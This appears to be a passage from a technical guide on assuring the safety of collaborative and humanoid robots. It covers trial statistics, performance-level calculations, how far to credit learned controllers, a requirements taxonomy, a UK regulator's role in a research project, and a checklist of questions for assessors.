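Testers need to record the electrical signals and a high-speed video of the arm against a common clock. Ding and colleagues planned their measurements this way so that they could tell how much of a delay came from the sensor, the controller, the radio and the robot. The total delay alone would not show which of these to fix.

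The distracted-worker test is harder to repeat than the others because a person is surprised only once. In the driving experiments, people took over about a second faster the second time. Thirty useful results therefore require about thirty workers, or long gaps between tests. The other tests, with 30 intrusions in each of four phases and 30 emergency stops in each of five phases, total 270 trials and take nine hours at two minutes per trial.

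### What the trials can prove

If a stop fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a perfect record rules out any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still possible is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
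| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ding's humanoid passed all 12 of its communication trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%. If one of the four ways of cutting the link causes a problem that the others do not, only three trials test for it, and the upper limit rises to 63%. Similarly, the 270 trials in the bracket cell justify an upper limit of about 1% for every phase only if all the phases have the same failure rate, which is partly what the tests are meant to check.

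Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials if none fail and about 4,700 if one does. If engineers change the design after a failure, the count should start again because the earlier successes came from a different system.

Even after 3,000 successes, the stop may still fail too often in use. If the worker reaches through the curtain for each of the cell's 125 brackets an hour, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean one failed stop every eight hours on average.

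Trials are much better at exposing design errors than at proving that failures are rare. A gripper that opens when the power fails will do so almost every time, and even a defect that shows up in one stop out of ten has a 96% chance of appearing within 30 trials. An assessor should use fault injection to find such errors and rely on other evidence to show that the failure rate is low.

### Where performance level d comes from

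Performance level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing would require running a cell for about three million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take 750 years at 4,000 hours a year. A company with 1,000 cells would accumulate those hours in nine months, but people would already be working beside the arms during that time.

The designer therefore calculates the level from the structure of the circuits and data on their parts. As Ding and colleagues explain, the inputs are the degree of redundancy, the average time before each part fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that the system detects, and the system's resistance to causes that disable both channels. The designer scores this resistance with a checklist, and the design must get at least 65 points.

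For a part that wears out with use, such as a contactor, the failure time depends on how often it switches. Suppose the maker's tests show that 10% of its contactors fail dangerously within two million operations, which the standard's method converts to an average of 20 million. The designer plans for 20 operations a day on 250 days a year:

| How the cell uses the contactor | Operations a year | Average time to a dangerous failure | Failures per hour |
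|---|---|---|---|
| Only for emergency stops, faults and shutdowns | 5,000 | 4,000 years | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Also every time a hand breaks the curtain | 500,000 | 40 years | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

A change in the wiring makes the same contactor 100 times more likely to fail in any given hour. After that change, a single contactor would not meet performance level d, so the design would depend on the second contactor and on promptly detecting when the first one welds. The assessor should therefore check the calculation's assumptions against how the cell is actually used.

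The calculation covers random hardware failures but not mistakes such as a mistyped force limit. Fault injection can find those mistakes, so a safety case needs both kinds of evidence.

### What to argue for a learned controller

A neural network has no electrical contacts to wear out, and its maker supplies no failure data. Engineers disagree about whether to count any risk reduction from it in a safety case.

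*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) takes a sceptical view of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into motion. It argues that such a model cannot represent the consequences of its actions or decline to act, so its output should count only as a proposal for a separate safety shield to check. The poor results in the survey by Kube and colleagues support this caution, although their criteria also cover matters such as the cost of integration.

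The opposing view is that engineers can train some safety into the model. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes several attempts. Google's Gemini Robotics received extra training on safety data, guided by written principles. RationalVLA can output a signal that refuses an unsafe or invalid command, and GPI can pause, ask for help or plan again when it is uncertain. These examples show that the sceptics' claim about declining to act is too broad. But they don't provide a failure rate, and a model that has learned to refuse commands can still fail to refuse one.

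The better argument for giving credit to learned systems is that some dangers are hard to express as limits. If someone reached into the bin from behind, a shield that checked only speed and position would let the gripper close on a gloved hand. To stop the gripper, the robot would have to recognise the hand, and learned systems are good at recognition. In the bracket cell, a panel behind the bin keeps hands out more cheaply, but a robot that helps patients out of bed can't be separated from them by a panel.

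For the bracket cell, the sceptics' position is right and has few drawbacks. The assessor should ask whether the main claim still holds if the network sends the worst commands it can. The assessor can separately credit the network for how rarely people have to reach in. At 125 picks an hour, engineers can collect 3,000 picks in 24 hours of work. If none of those picks needs a worker, they can show that the rate is below 0.1%. They would have to repeat this test after every retraining.

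A humanoid robot's safety case must cover its balancing software, because the robot's safe state depends on it. Templates for safety cases have begun to appear, such as those in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which deals with cars. An assessor can use a template to identify missing evidence, which someone must then produce.

### Checking for missing requirements

A convincing safety case can still leave out a whole topic. The taxonomy by Mavridou and colleagues can be used to check for missing topics. They sorted 361 requirements for human-robot teams, collected from 14 sources, into 21 subcategories. They then tested the subcategories on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, and 412 (92%) fit.

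The other 36 fitted one of the six broad categories but none of the subcategories. Of these, 21 concerned the robot's social presentation and keeping users engaged, nine explainability and acceptance, and six monitoring the robot's own performance. The last group matters most for the bracket cell, where a worn gripper might miss slightly more brackets every week without triggering an alarm.

The subcategories that stayed almost empty are more revealing:

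| Subcategory | Among the 361 | Among the 448 | A requirement for the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure recovery | 11 | 1 | The display shows the type and severity of a fault, not just "error" |
| System initiation | 4 | 3 | After an emergency stop, only a deliberate command from outside the arm's reach starts it |
| Override and shut-down | 11 | 4 | Anyone can stop the arm, whoever has control |
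| Limits of decision aids | 3 | 0 | The display shows "cause unknown" when the robot cannot identify the fault |

Among the manufacturing requirements in the second set, 39 of the 43 on safety concerned the workspace, and none concerned failure recovery. Mavridou and colleagues conclude that specifications neglect failure, restart and handover. That is plausible, but they chose the second set by hand, drew mainly on one research conference, and discarded 375 of 823 candidate statements as not about teamwork. Machinery standards outside the sample do contain rules on restarting. The numbers justify using the taxonomy as a checklist, but they are weaker evidence of what factories specify.

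The five experts interviewed noticed another imbalance in the requirements, which describe in detail the information a robot should give people but cover much less of the information it should have about them. An assessor could ask what the bracket cell does if a worker is slow, tired or new to the job.

### What CSI:Cobot learned with the regulator

CSI:Cobot, a British research project on the safety of collaborative robots, involved a regulator during the research. Nicholas Hall, a specialist inspector at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), attended weekly meetings with a team of about 15, according to the University of York's *Making safety assurance "regulator friendly"*. Hall explained which risks an inspector would ask about. He also recommended changes to the project's digital twin, a computer model of the cell, so it would reflect risks in real workplaces.

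The practical lesson is to show an inspector the argument while it is still easy to change. Hall also saw attitudes moving away from "AI + safety = no thanks". This is one participant's account, published by a project partner, and is not evidence that the cells became safer. Hall thought he would probably have reached similar views without the project, only later.

The project's leader, James Law, considered gaining the confidence of companies and regulators the main obstacle to using these robots. The University of York says that digital twins could eventually help to write safety cases automatically. An assessor should be careful with such a case, because an error in the digital twin could affect both the design and the evidence for it. The PRISM monitor, for example, missed many more unsafe states when its developers changed the friction of the simulated floor.

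Law's *How can we help regulatory organisations keep pace with technology developments?* recommends joint research, pilot projects and outside advice on new guidance or unusual accidents, but not for routine inspections. HSE has since taken a similar approach. Mills & Reeve's *Health and Safety Executive announces plans to create joint industry guidance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 HSE announced plans for joint guidance on collaborative robots with two industry partners. According to British Safety Council's *HSE and RIO join forces at London Tech Week*, HSE did this because fear of non-compliance was holding companies back.

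### Questions that could sink the design

An assessor can ask the designer these questions before reading the full safety case. Any one answer in the right-hand column is enough to send the design back.

| Question | Answer that sinks the design |
|---|---|
| What is the safe state in each phase? | "It stops", for every phase |
| How long does that state last without power? | Nobody has tested it |
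| What is the longest stopping time you measured? | Only the average is available |
| What if the learned controller sends the worst command it can? | "It was trained not to" |
| Which single cause could disable both safety channels? | Nobody has looked for one |
| Who has control right now, and how can they tell? | Two people, or nobody |
| What happens if the person you call never comes? | The danger grows while the machine waits |
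| How does a trapped person get out with the power off? | Someone has to turn the power back on |
| Can one action both clear a stop and start the arm? | Yes |
| Can someone start the arm without knowing who is beside it? | Yes |
| What share of alarms are real? | Nobody keeps count |
| What could stop every machine at once, and how long would the last one wait for help? | The plan assumes that faults are independent |
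| Who reads the records of misuse, and can they halt the cell? | Nobody, or someone without that authority |
| What has changed since the tests? | The gripper, the floor or the software, with no new tests |
| Which tests did the design fail along the way? | None, because nobody tried to make it fail |
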